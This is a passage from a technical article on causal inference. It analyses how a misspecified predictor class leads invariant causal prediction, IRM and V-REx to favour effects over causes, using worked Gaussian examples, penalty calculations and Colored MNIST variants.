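When we subtract this line from $Y$, the squares cancel and leave $\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_Y - \eta_2)$, which is normal with variance 0.25. This remainder is independent of $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the sum and difference of two independent normal variables with equal variance are independent. The line $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ is therefore the exact conditional mean of $Y$ in every environment, whatever the distribution of $X_1$.

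Here is what happens to each set of inputs when $X_1$ has mean 0 in one environment and mean 2 in the other.

| Inputs | Best line, mean 0 | Best line, mean 2 | Linear test | Test with the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0.25$ | $4.25$ | rejects | rejects |
| $X_1$ | $0.25 + x_1$ | $-1.75 + 3x_1$ | rejects | accepts |
| $X_2$ | $0.5x_2$ | $1.05 + 0.71x_2$ | rejects | rejects |
| $X_1, X_2$ | $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | accepts | accepts |

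Accepting $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is correct, because the distribution of $Y$ given both inputs is the same in the two environments. ICP allows for such sets by taking the intersection of all accepted sets. With the right model class, $\{X_1\}$ is also accepted, and its intersection with $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is the true cause. The straight-line class wrongly rejects $\{X_1\}$, so no accepted set excludes $X_2$. This error is easy to overlook because ICP's users mostly worry about accepting false sets.

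With enough data, a test at the 5% level accepts $\{X_1, X_2\}$ about 95% of the time and almost always rejects the other three sets. ICP therefore returns $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, as a cause with probability of about 95%, although its guarantee is that such errors occur with probability at most 5%. An analyst who believed the result would expect $Y to rise by half a unit when an intervention raises $X_2$ by one unit, but the intervention would not change $Y$.

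The error arises partly because the environments disturb only $X_1$. If one environment also shifted $X_2$ by a constant $c$, the intercept of the joint line would move by $-c/2$ in that environment, the test would also reject $\{X_1, X_2\}$, and ICP would return nothing.

### Two causal orders for the same data

Heinze-Deml and colleagues say their example was motivated by the theory in *Causal inference in partially linear structural equation models* (Rothenhäusler, Ernest and Bühlmann, 2016), which explains why the wrong answer fits so well. The theory covers systems in which each variable is a sum of functions of its parents plus normal noise, where some of the functions are linear and others are not. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider an arrow from $i$ to $j$ where $j$'s other parents are exactly the parents of $i$. They prove that, under a standard assumption called faithfulness,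 a system of the same kind with that arrow reversed can produce the same distribution if and only if the effect of $i$ on $j$ is linear.

The arrow from $Y$ to $X_2$ in Example 3 meets this condition. Both variables have $X_1$ as a parent, and $Y$ enters the equation for $X_2$ linearly. The reversed system is

$$X_2 = X_1^2 + \text{noise of variance } 1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2 + \text{noise of variance } 0.25.$$

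In this system, $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$, and the equation for $Y$ is linear. Data from environments that disturb only $X_1$ cannot distinguish the two systems, however much we collect. ICP with the right model class reports $\{X_1\}$, which is correct in both systems. Linear ICP reports $\{X_1, X_2\}$, the parents of $Y$ in the reversed system, only because the reversed equation is linear.

### How finely tuned is it?

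The reversed equation is not usually straight. Heinze-Deml and colleagues say that the functions have to be "fine-tuned" and give the general recipe. Let $h$ be any curve and set

$$f(x) = \alpha x + \beta h(x), \qquad g(x) = h(x) - \gamma f(x), \qquad Y = f(X_1) + \eta_Y, \qquad X_2 = g(X_1) + \gamma Y + \eta_2.$$

Then $X_2 = h(X_1) + \gamma\eta_Y + \eta_2$, and the same reasoning as before gives

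$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2] = \alpha X_1 + (\beta - k)\,h(X_1) + kX_2, \qquad k = \frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta_Y)}{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta_Y) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta_2)}.$$

The curve disappears only if $\beta = k$. The example uses $h(x) = x^2$, $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and equal noise variances make $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

So the example needs two coincidences: $X_1$ must enter both equations through the same curve, up to a multiple and a linear term, and the noise variances must have the right ratio. Rothenhäusler and colleagues discuss a related case in which curved effects cancel along two paths. They call it "arguably a degenerate scenario" because the space of possible functions has infinitely many dimensions, but add that faithfulness does not exclude it. Their argument is weaker in a finite sample. Over a short enough range, almost any smooth curve is close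 to a parabola, and any two parabolas are multiples of each other up to a linear term. The first coincidence then holds approximately without any tuning, and only the noise variances still have to satisfy a condition.

That condition is easy to relax. Let $\eta_2$ have variance $v$ instead of 0.5 and write $X_1 = \mu + Z$. Once a regression has removed the linear dependence on $X_1$, what is left of $Y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(Z^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + \eta_Y$, and what is left of $X_2$ is $(Z^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + \eta_Y + \eta_2$. Their covariance is 0.75 and the variance of the second is $1 + v$, so the coefficient on $X_2$ in the joint fit is $0.75/(1+v)$ in every environment. The coefficient on $X_1$ is its slope in a regression on $X_1$ alone, $1 + \mu$, minus the part that now goes through $X_2$:

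$$1 + \mu - \frac{0.75}{1+v}\cdot 2\mu = 1 + \mu\Big(1 - \frac{1.5}{1+v}\Big).$$

At $v = 0.5$ the bracket is zero. At $v = 0.6$ it is 0.0625, so the coefficient on $X_1$ moves from 1 to 1.125 between the two environments, while the slope for the true cause alone still moves from 1 to 3. The next table adds the approximate probability that an ordinary 5% test for equal coefficients detects the difference with 200 observations per environment.

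| Variance of $\eta_2$ | Coefficient on $X_1$ in the joint fit, mean 0 and mean 2 | Chance of rejecting $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | Chance of rejecting $\{X_1\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 0.6 | 1 and 1.125 | 14% | nearly 100% |
| 1.0 | 1 and 1.5 | 96% | nearly 100% |

With a variance of 0.6, ICP still returns the wrong set about 86% of the time. The test would need around 1,700 observations per environment to reject the wrong set 80% of the time, but only a few dozen to reject the true cause. Between those sample sizes ICP returns an effect as a cause, and beyond them it returns nothing. The noise variance has to be tuned exactly only if data are unlimited, but it still has to be fairly close with limited data. If it is doubled, 200 observations are enough to reject the wrong set, and halving it has much the same effect.

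### A weaker test can give the right answer

The result depends on the choice of test. With equally many observations at means 0 and 2, the fast test of Peters and colleagues, which compares only the means and variances of pooled residuals, accepts $\{X_1\}$, just as it accepts $X$ in the quadratic example. It also accepts $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and rejects the other two sets. The intersection is $\{X_1\}$, so ICP returns the correct answer, but it does so because the test cannot detect the change in slope.

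This lucky result disappears when there are four times as many observations at mean 0 as at mean 2. The pooled slope then drops from 2 to about 1.74, and the mean residuals differ by about 0.53 between the environments. A moderate sample is enough to detect this difference, so the method returns the wrong set.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues consider this insensitivity a defect, because two different linear mechanisms can also leave similar residuals around a pooled line. They suggest also checking whether the residuals in each environment are uncorrelated with the inputs. The manual for the method's R package, *Invariant Causal Prediction* (Meinshausen, 2019), lists the comparison of means and variances as the default and the correlation check as an option. In Example 3 with equal samples, the correlation between $X_1$ and the pooled residuals is $-0.67$ in one environment and $+0.67$ in the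 other, so the stricter option rejects the true cause and returns $\{X_1, X_2\}$. A more sensitive test helps detect mechanisms that really differ, but when the model class is wrong, it is also more likely to reject a mechanism that hasn't changed.

### When every set fails

In their original paper, Peters and colleagues discuss what happens if the model assumptions are false. If the true parents still pass the test, the coverage guarantee holds. If they and every other set fail, the output is empty. The guarantee still holds because an empty set contains no false causes, but the method has no power to find true ones.

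This depends on how the intersection of no sets is defined. An intersection normally contains the elements common to all the sets on a list, and if the list is empty, every element qualifies. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) points out that by this convention the intersection of no sets is the full set of inputs. ICP would then declare every input a cause when the model is so wrong that the test rejects every set. Heinze-Deml and colleagues avoid this by defining the output as empty in that case.

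Their 27,478 simulations used a graph of six variables with linear, kinked, square-root and sine-shaped effects. Linear ICP mostly returned the empty set, and it named a false cause less than 5% of the time. This is good evidence that a wrong model class usually reduces power rather than leading ICP to name false causes. But the simulations were an easier test than Example 3, because whenever the target had descendants, the interventions acted on at least one of them. Such interventions help to detect sets that contain an effect of the target.

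They also advise analysts who don't know whether the relationships are linear to start with linear ICP and move on to a nonlinear version if, for example, the test rejects all linear models. That works when linear ICP fails by rejecting every model. But in Examples 2 and 3 a linear model passes the test comfortably, so the analyst would have no reason to move on.

### Proposition 5 and the assumption that Example 3 breaks

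In the remaining case, the true parents fail but some set containing a non-parent passes. Peters and colleagues argue that even then the mistake is not too severe. Their Proposition 5 states that the sets that pass have only ancestors of $Y$ in common, so ICP may return an indirect cause of $Y$ but not an effect of it. Example 3 contradicts this conclusion, so it must violate one of the proposition's assumptions.

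The proposition adds the environment to the causal graph as a variable $E$, with an arrow to every variable that an intervention disturbs. It assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies. It counts a set $S$ as passing if the whole distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$, whatever its shape, is the same in all environments. Under these assumptions, $S$ passes exactly when conditioning on it blocks every path between $E$ and $Y$.

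Suppose such a set contains non-ancestors of $Y$. The proof picks one of them, $W$, from which no chain of arrows leads to any other member of $S$, and shows that $S$ still passes without it:

- Paths that avoid $W$ stay blocked.
- If a path runs into $W$ from both sides, $W$ is a common effect on that path. A common effect lets dependence through only when one conditions on it or on something it affects, so leaving $W$ out blocks the path.
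- If the path leaves $W$ along an arrow, it cannot follow arrows forward all the way to $Y$, since $W$ is not an ancestor of $Y$, nor to $E$, which has no incoming arrows. Somewhere two arrows must meet head to head, at a variable that $W$ affects. Neither that variable nor anything it affects is in $S$, so the path is blocked there.

Repeating this step removes every non-ancestor, and the ancestors that remain form a set that passes.

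In Example 3, the argument removes $X_2$ from $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and concludes that $\{X_1\}$ passes. Faithfulness holds, and $\{X_1\}$ does pass the proposition's general test. But the analyst runs linear ICP, which requires both an unchanged distribution and a linear relationship, and dropping $X_2$ preserves only the first. Proposition 5 allows for hidden variables and interventions on the target, but it does not cover a linear test applied to a nonlinear mechanism.

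Peters and colleagues do not make this distinction clearly. When they discuss the errors in their own application, they say they have argued that nonlinearities lead to rejection of the whole model rather than to false positives. Example 3 is a counterexample to that claim. It comes from a later paper, two of whose three authors also worked on the original.

### The guard in the yeast study

In that application, Peters and colleagues searched for causal effects among the genes of baker's yeast. They had activity measurements for 6,170 genes from 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains with one gene deleted in each. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. To check a claim that gene A affects gene B, they held out the strain without gene A and checked whether gene B's activity in that strain fell in the outermost 1% on either side of its usual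 range. Random guesses pass this check 9.2% of the time.

They expected the linear model to be wrong for many genes, so they made no claim about a target gene unless at least one set of inputs had a p-value above 0.1. To account for the number of genes, they rejected an individual set only if its p-value was below 0.01 divided by 1,479, or about 0.000007. Without the 0.1 cutoff, a set with a p-value of 0.0001 would count as invariant, and ICP would take the intersection of sets that all fit very badly.

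With the guard at 0.1, the fast test produced eight gene pairs, six of them correct. Lowering the guard to 0.01 raised the total to 21 pairs, but only three of the 13 extra pairs were correct, for nine in all. Peters and colleagues took this as a sign that the guard keeps out spurious results. The numbers are small, though, and with their slower test, which compares coefficients, lowering the guard raised the share of correct pairs, from three of four to six of seven.

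Meinshausen builds the guard into the R package as a goodness-of-fit cutoff. The default cutoff is 0.01 or the level of the test, whichever is higher, which is looser than the one in the yeast study. The package also reports whether it rejected the whole model, so a user can tell whether an empty output is due to misfit or to uninformative environments.

The guard would do little for Example 3, because the set $\{X_1, X_2\}$ fits perfectly and its p-value falls below 0.1 only 10% of the time, as it would for any correct model. In the version with noise variance 0.6 and 200 observations per environment, the guard discards the target roughly 22% of the time. It becomes useful when the sample is large and the rejection threshold is very low. With 1,700 observations per environment, the wrong set would pass the yeast study's threshold about 95% of the time, and the guard would stop it nearly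 90% of the time.

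## How IRM and V-REx rank a causal and a spurious predictor

ICP accepts or rejects sets of inputs, while IRM and V-REx give every predictor a score, the sum of its risks plus a penalty, which training minimizes. A wrong predictor class can therefore give a higher score to a predictor based on the true cause than to one based on a spurious feature, rather than cause a false rejection as it can in ICP. An example with two inputs is small enough to work out exactly.

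### Two environments and two candidate lines

Take the quadratic mechanism again and add an effect of the target:

$$X_1 \sim N(\mu,\ 0.5), \qquad Y = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \eta.$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.5 in both environments. In the first environment, $\mu = 0$ and $\eta$ has variance 0.5; in the second, $\mu = 2$ and $\eta$ has variance 1. The mechanism for $Y$ is the same in both, while the mechanism for $X_2$ changes. A method for finding invariant predictors should therefore keep $X_1$ and drop $X_2$. The predictor class again consists of straight lines.

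As before, the pooled line in $X_1$ is $0.25 + 2x_1$, with a risk of 1.125 in each environment. The line in $X_2$ depends on the mean and variance of $Y$, which are 0.25 and 1.125 in the first environment and 4.25 and 5.125 in the second. With equally many observations from each, the pooled variance of $Y$ is the average variance within environments, 3.125, plus the variance of the two means, 4, for a total of 7.125. The noise $\eta$ adds 0.75 on average, so $X_2$ has variance 7.875. The covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ equals the variance of $Y$, so the slope is $7.125/7.875 \approx 0.905$ and the intercept is $2.25 \times 0.095 \approx 0.214$.

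The error of this line is $0.095\,Y - 0.214 - 0.905\,\eta$. Its mean is $-0.190$ in the first environment and $+0.190$ in the second, so the risks are

$$0.010 + 0.409 + 0.036 \approx 0.46 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.046 + 0.819 + 0.036 \approx 0.90,$$

where the three terms come from $Y$, from $\eta$ and from the squared mean. The spurious line predicts better in both environments. That alone is no surprise, since $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $Y$, and the penalty exists to correct for exactly this kind of advantage.

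### The IRMv1 penalty favours the spurious line

For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty in an environment is $4\,(\mathbb{E}_e[f(Y-f)])^2$, where $f$ is the prediction. The residuals of the causal line average to zero in each environment, so only their covariance with the prediction counts. The best slope is 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second, while the pooled slope is 2, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(Y-f)] = 2 \times 0.5 \times (b_e - 2) = \mp 1.$$

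The causal line has a penalty of 4 in each environment, or 8 in total. For the spurious line, the means and the covariance contribute $-0.084$ and $-0.312$ in the first environment, which sum to $-0.396$, and $0.773$ and $-0.377$ in the second, which sum to $+0.396$. Its total penalty is therefore $8 \times 0.396^2 \approx 1.26$.

With penalty weight $\lambda$, the IRMv1 objective is therefore $2.25 + 8\lambda$ for the causal line and about $1.36 + 1.26\lambda$ for the spurious one. The spurious line has the lower objective for every $\lambda$, and the gap widens as $\lambda$ grows.

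In the first environment, the best multiplier for the causal line's predictions is 0.52, because the line is about twice as steep as it should be there. The best multiplier for the spurious line is 0.74. Regressing on $X_2$ separately in each environment gives slopes of 0.69 and 0.84, which are much closer together than the causal slopes of 1 and 3. The spurious relationship does vary between environments, but the causal one appears to vary more because the model fits a straight line to a relationship that bends.

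The ranking doesn't depend on which environment has the noisier $X_2$. Swapping the two noise variances raises the spurious predictor's penalty to 5.19, still below 8, and leaves the summed risk at 1.36.

The spurious line can predict much worse than the causal line when someone intervenes on $X_2$. Suppose $X_1$ still has mean 2, but $X_2$ is held at 0. The spurious line then predicts 0.214 for everybody, and its mean squared error is $(4.25 - 0.214)^2 + 5.125 \approx 21.4$. The causal line's error remains 1.125.

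These are two candidates, and training would search over all lines in both inputs. At $\lambda = 0$ the best such line is $0.1 + 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$, which beats both candidates on risk and on penalty:

| Predictor | Risk, first and second environment | IRMv1 penalty | Error with $X_2$ held at 0, mean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 + 2x_1$ | 1.125 and 1.125 | 8.00 | 1.125 |
| $0.214 + 0.905x_2$ | 0.46 and 0.90 | 1.26 | 21.4 |
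| $0.1 + 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ | 0.36 and 0.54 | 0.77 | 9.5 |
| $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2$ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The penalty makes matters slightly worse. At $\lambda = 1$, numerical minimization moves the line to roughly $0.12 + 0.66x_1 + 0.67x_2$. This raises the weight on the effect and lowers the weight on the cause, although the penalty is meant to do the opposite.

### How much curvature it takes

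Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to tolerate mild misspecification because its objective depends smoothly on the covariances in the training data, whereas a method based on hypothesis tests has a threshold. To check this, we replace the coefficient $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on the squared term with a general $h$. The causal penalty becomes $8h^2(1+2h)^2$, and the other figures are calculated as before.

| $h$ | Penalty, line in $X_1$ | Penalty, line in $X_2$ | Summed risk, line in $X_1$ | Summed risk, line in $X_2$ |
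|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 8.00 | 1.26 | 2.25 | 1.36 |

They are right about mild cases, because the causal line does better on both terms up to a coefficient of almost 0.2. From about 0.22 upwards it does worse on both, so the choice of $\lambda$ no longer affects which of these two candidates ranks higher.

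The amount of curvature that counts as mild depends on how far apart the environments are. Here, a coefficient of 0.25 is already too large, even though it adds only 0.03 to the residual variance within each environment.

### Adding the squared term

If the class also contains $x_1^2$, it contains the true mechanism. The residual is then $\varepsilon$, which is independent of the prediction, so the penalty is zero in both environments. The risk is 0.5 in each, and the sum of 1.0 is lower than the spurious line's 1.36.

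A regression on $x_1$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2$ still uses the effect when $\lambda = 0$. Its solution is $0.6\,(x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2) + 0.4x_2$, with risks of 0.26 and 0.34 and a penalty of 0.0128. The causal curve scores better than this once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 31, whereas no weight could favour the cause in the comparison of the two lines.

That doesn't guarantee that IRMv1 returns the causal curve from these data. The class has four coefficients and the two environments impose only two constraints, so other functions that use $x_2$ also satisfy both and have lower risk. This is a separate problem caused by having too few environments. In the simulations of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training until the environments outnumbered the spurious dimensions.

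Adding environments fixes that problem but makes misspecification worse. The true curve has zero penalty however many environments we add, as long as they don't change the mechanism. A straight line in $X_1$ can't match the curve everywhere, and each environment that shifts $X_1$ to a new location adds a constraint that the line will usually violate.

### Strict enforcement leaves almost nothing

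As $\lambda$ grows, IRMv1 approaches the constrained version of IRM. For linear predictors and squared error, Arjovsky and colleagues describe each environment's constraint as an ellipsoid through the origin in the space of coefficients. A predictor counts as invariant if it lies on every ellipsoid.

With a single input and an intercept, the ellipsoids are ellipses. For a line $c + px_1$, the condition $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ becomes

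$$c^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}c + \tfrac{1}{2}p \qquad \text{and} \qquad (c + 2p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 = 4.25c + 10p.$$

One solution is $c = p = 0$. To find the others, write $c = rp$ and eliminate $p$, which leaves $4r^3 + 8.5r^2 - r + 2.75 = 0$. This cubic has a single real root, $r \approx -2.355$, and it gives the line

$$0.035 - 0.015\,x_1.$$

So only two lines in $X_1$ satisfy both constraints: the zero function and an almost flat line that slopes in the wrong direction. Their risks are about 1.19 in the first environment and 23.19 in the second. If the mechanism were linear, the ellipses would also cross at the causal coefficients, but its curvature removes that crossing.

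Even with $X_2$ as a second input, every line that satisfies the two constraints stays close to zero and lowers the summed risk of 24.375 by less than 0.01. In this example, strict IRMv1 over straight lines therefore picks neither the cause nor the effect.

In the penalized version, the zero function scores better than the causal line when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.8, but it scores better than the spurious line only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 18.3. Between these values, the spurious line, which uses the effect, scores best of the three and the causal line scores worst.

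Arjovsky and colleagues describe a similar collapse for $Y = X^2$ in a dialogue between two students. One student suggests that when the model class has low capacity, cross-validation should be used to reduce the penalty and fall back on ordinary training. That avoids the collapse, but it would not recover the cause here. Ordinary training returns $0.1 + 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$, and this function would also predict well on held-out validation data from the same two environments.

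A different penalty can avoid the collapse. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) work with two environments and push a linear predictor towards the point where the gradients of the two risks are equal, though not necessarily zero. When the inputs include a constant, their equations have a single solution in the example, $0.75 + 2x_1$, which gives $X_2$ no weight and has a risk of 1.375 in each environment.

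That is a far better answer than zero, but partly by luck. The weight on $X_2$ is zero because the two distributions of $X_1$ are mirror images of each other, and it would not be zero if the variance of $X_1$ doubled in the second environment. The slope of 2 also does not fit either environment. Berarducci and colleagues say the limit can be read causally only if, among other conditions, the conditional mean is linear in the causes. Otherwise it is only a stable predictor. They suggest adding spline terms when their equations have no solution, but the equations in this example have one, so an analyst would not know to add them.

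### V-REx and the accident of equal risks

The causal line has a risk of 1.125 in both environments, so its V-REx penalty is zero. The spurious line's risks differ by 0.446, so their variance is 0.050. With penalty weight $\beta$, the causal line scores 2.25 and the spurious line scores about $1.36 + 0.050\beta$, so the causal line has the lower score once $\beta$ exceeds 18. The variance of the zero function's risks is 121, so the V-REx penalty does not favor collapsing to it.

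V-REx therefore does better than IRMv1 at comparing the two candidates, but it does not pick the causal line when choosing among all lines in both inputs. The line $-0.02 + 1.10x_1 + 0.52x_2$ has a risk of about 0.49 in each environment, so it has practically no penalty and less than half the causal line's risk. Misspecification is only part of the reason. The proof in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* requires three distinct interventions on every input, and with only two environments, a model class that includes $x_1^2$ would leave similar room for a non-causal predictor with nearly equal risks.

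The causal line's zero penalty is also a coincidence of the design. The pooled line is too steep by 1 in the first environment and too shallow by 1 in the second, and $X_1$ has the same spread in both, so the misfit adds the same 0.625 to the noise variance in each. If we double the variance of $X_1$ in the second environment, the pooled line becomes $0.16 + 2.21x_1$ and its risks in the two environments are 1.37 and 1.63. The noise is the same in both, so this difference comes entirely from the misfit.

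Adding an environment between the two has a stronger effect. Let $X_1$ have mean 1 and variance 0.5 there, and let $\eta$ have variance 0.75.

| Pooled line | Risk at mean 0 | Risk at mean 1 | Risk at mean 2 | Variance of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 + 2x_1$ | 1.15 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 0.039 |
| $0.24 + 0.88x_2$ | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.036 |

The causal line fits best in the middle, where its slope matches that of the curve. Its risks now vary slightly more than those of the spurious line, and they are higher on average, so V-REx prefers the spurious line for every $\beta$. The margin in the variance is narrow, and another choice of noise in the middle environment could reverse it. But the zero penalty is gone, and nothing about the mechanism has changed. The curve $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2$ has a risk of 0.5 in all three environments. (Unequal noise in $Y$ can spoil V-REx too, even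 with the right class.)

### Why the published theory says covariate shift is harmless

These results seem to contradict the well-known statements that IRM learns the same predictor as ordinary training under covariate shift and that there is then nothing for IRM to correct. Both statements are correct under an assumption that is easy to overlook.

The idea goes back to the dialogue in Arjovsky and colleagues, where the students discuss the "realizable" case, in which some function in the class has zero error in every environment. That function is therefore invariant, and ordinary training moves towards it as the training error falls to zero. The students add that this would take data from many environments. Zero error is a very strong condition because it rules out noise, so the example here would not be realizable in this sense even with the squared term.

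In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) assume much less. Their Proposition 4 assumes that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the same function $m(x)$ in all environments, every environment covers the whole input space, losses and gradients are bounded, and the model class is finite and contains $m$. They prove that, with enough data, both empirical risk minimization (ERM) and IRM come as close as desired to the risk of $m$. When the class is large, the two guarantees require almost the same amount of data, because the extra term for IRM does not grow with the size of the class. On a version of Colored MNIST (coloured images of handwritten digits) with covariate shift, neither method clearly outperformed the other.

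The core of the argument takes two steps:

- The residual $Y - m(X)$ averages to zero at every $x$. Hence $\mathbb{E}_e[m(X)(Y - m(X))] = 0$ in every environment, whatever the distribution of the inputs, and $m$ satisfies the IRM constraint.
- No function has a lower squared error than $m$ in any environment. So no other function that satisfies the constraint can beat it, and ordinary training has no better choice either.

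Both steps assume that $m$ belongs to the class. Without this assumption, ordinary training and strict IRMv1 can return very different predictors. For example, when the class contains only lines in $X_1$, so that the shift is a pure covariate shift, ordinary training returns the best line for the pooled data, $0.25 + 2x_1$, which has a risk of 1.125 in each environment. Strict IRMv1 can't return this line because it violates the constraint. The lines that satisfy the constraint predict poorly, and strict IRMv1 returns the nearly flat one, with risks of 1.19 and 23.19.

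*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* argues more directly that IRM should neither help nor harm under covariate shift. If only the distribution of the inputs differs, the inputs themselves are already a representation with the same conditional distribution of $Y$ everywhere. By this argument, any predictor is then invariant, so a method that only promotes invariance should not improve on ordinary training.

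The premise is true for the line $0.25 + 2x_1$. The prediction determines $x_1$, so the mean of $Y$ given the prediction is the same function in both environments. If the predictor $w$ on top of the representation could be any function, it could turn the line into the parabola, which is optimal in both environments. But IRMv1 only lets $w$ multiply the prediction by a number. The best multiplier is 0.52 in one environment and 1.05 in the other, so the penalty is positive and training moves away from the line.

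The argument therefore requires a rich enough class for either the representation or the predictor on top of it. If both are linear, IRM's constraint does affect the solution. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the scalar form can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting predictors that are not invariant.

The same paragraph of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives low-capacity models as a reason to use V-REx, because equalizing the risks makes such a model use more of its capacity on sparse regions of the inputs. This can improve prediction there, but it doesn't help distinguish causes from effects, because the penalty on a low-capacity model responds to where the model fits badly.

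### What recent work assumes

Papers from the last two years mostly make assumptions that rule the problem out. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) find that recovering the invariant part of the inputs can be computationally hard even when the data suffice in principle. They assume that the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment and, for their statistical results, also that $Y$ is linear in those features. Either assumption alone prevents apparent non-invariance. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) bounds the error of a model trained with an invariance penalty and lists realizability among its assumptions.

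*Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) gives a contrasting example, also with two inputs and a linear predictor. The target is $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, and only $X_2$, which is unrelated to $Y$, shifts between environments. The paper proves that V-REx and IRMv1 then put a weight of 1 on $X_1$ and 0 on $X_2$, though IRMv1 also needs the risk term to rule out the zero function. The mechanism is linear and the distribution of $X_1$ does not change, so neither condition for the failure is present.

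Patel shifts the causes of $Y$ in simulations with nonlinear mechanisms, and notes that the invariance of the parents is a property of the data generator, not of estimation. The same is true in the example above, where the simulation guarantees that the mechanism is invariant but the fitted line still differs between environments.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 on text by training a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, DistilBERT. Their two training environments differed in how strongly an artificial cue predicted the label, and at test time the cue's correlation with the label was reversed. IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The linear classifier was probably misspecified, but the experiments did not deliberately shift the meaningful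 content of the texts between environments. They are therefore good evidence that IRMv1 can remove a shortcut, but little evidence about what happens when the distribution of the causes shifts.

In a further experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues found that a large penalty lowered accuracy. They inserted actors' names into film reviews as a misleading cue for the reviewer's opinion. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 73.9% on the test reviews, and a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. With $\lambda = 10$ these figures were 74.5% and 14.6 points, and with $\lambda = 100$ they were 70.4% and 4.9 points. The names already had meaning for the language model, so the loss of accuracy may have nothing to do with misspecification. But a penalty that also suppresses useful signal would be expected to cause the same loss, and an analyst with only these figures could not tell the two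 explanations apart.

Grunenwald and colleagues also describe how the best predictor can change under a fixed mechanism for a reason unrelated to curvature. Suppose $Y = 1$ with probability 0.9 if a hidden cause $U$ is present and 0.1 if it is absent. The model observes only a proxy $Z$, which matches $U$ 90% of the time whether $U$ is present or absent. If $U$ is present in half the population, $P(Y = 1 \mid Z = 1)$ is 0.82. If $U$ is present in a tenth of the population, it is 0.50. The effect of $U$ on $Y$ and the reliability of the proxy are the same in both populations. A richer predictor class would not help, because these probabilities are already the exact conditional means of $Y$ given $Z = 1$. A change in how common each label is has a similar result when the inputs are effects of the label.

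## Colored MNIST with shifted digits

The examples so far used straight-line predictors, so the misfit was built in. It is less obvious that a neural network with thousands of weights has any misfit. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains the closest experiment with images, which changes the mix of handwritten digits between training environments and compares V-REx with IRM.

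### The original task

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into Colored MNIST, where a network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 (class 0) from 5 to 9 (class 1). They flipped a random 25% of the labels, then coloured each image red or green with a probability that depended on the resulting label. A green digit belongs to class 1 with probability 80% in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Shape is the causal feature, and colour is spurious because it is an effect of the label.

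A classifier that recognises every digit and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in all three environments. One that predicts from colour alone is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

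The paper marks some of its results on this task as obtained by tuning on the test set, which nobody could do in a real application. It also reports results from DomainBed, a benchmark suite, with hyperparameters chosen on data from the training environments only. The gap then disappears, with 52.0% for ordinary training, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. (DomainBed holds out each environment in turn, so these are averages over easy and hard tests.)

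V-REx should learn to predict from shape in the original task. Let $q$ be the share of images whose colour agrees with the label. The risk of any fixed predictor is linear in $q$, so a predictor with equal risk at $q = 0.8$ and $q = 0.9$ has the same risk at every $q$. This includes $q = 0.5$, where colour carries no information about the label and the best predictor uses shape alone. The argument requires the same mix of digits in both environments.

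### Three ways to shift the inputs

Each of the three variants either breaks that requirement or makes a similar change to colour. In each, a number $p$ between 0 and 0.5 controls the imbalance. The environments have the same mix at $p = 0.5$ and no overlap at $p = 0$.

| Variant | What $p$ controls | Which feature shifts | Label frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Share of digits 0 to 4 | Shape (causal) | Change |
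| Digit imbalance | Share of 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 0 and 5 removed | Shape (causal) | Stay the same |
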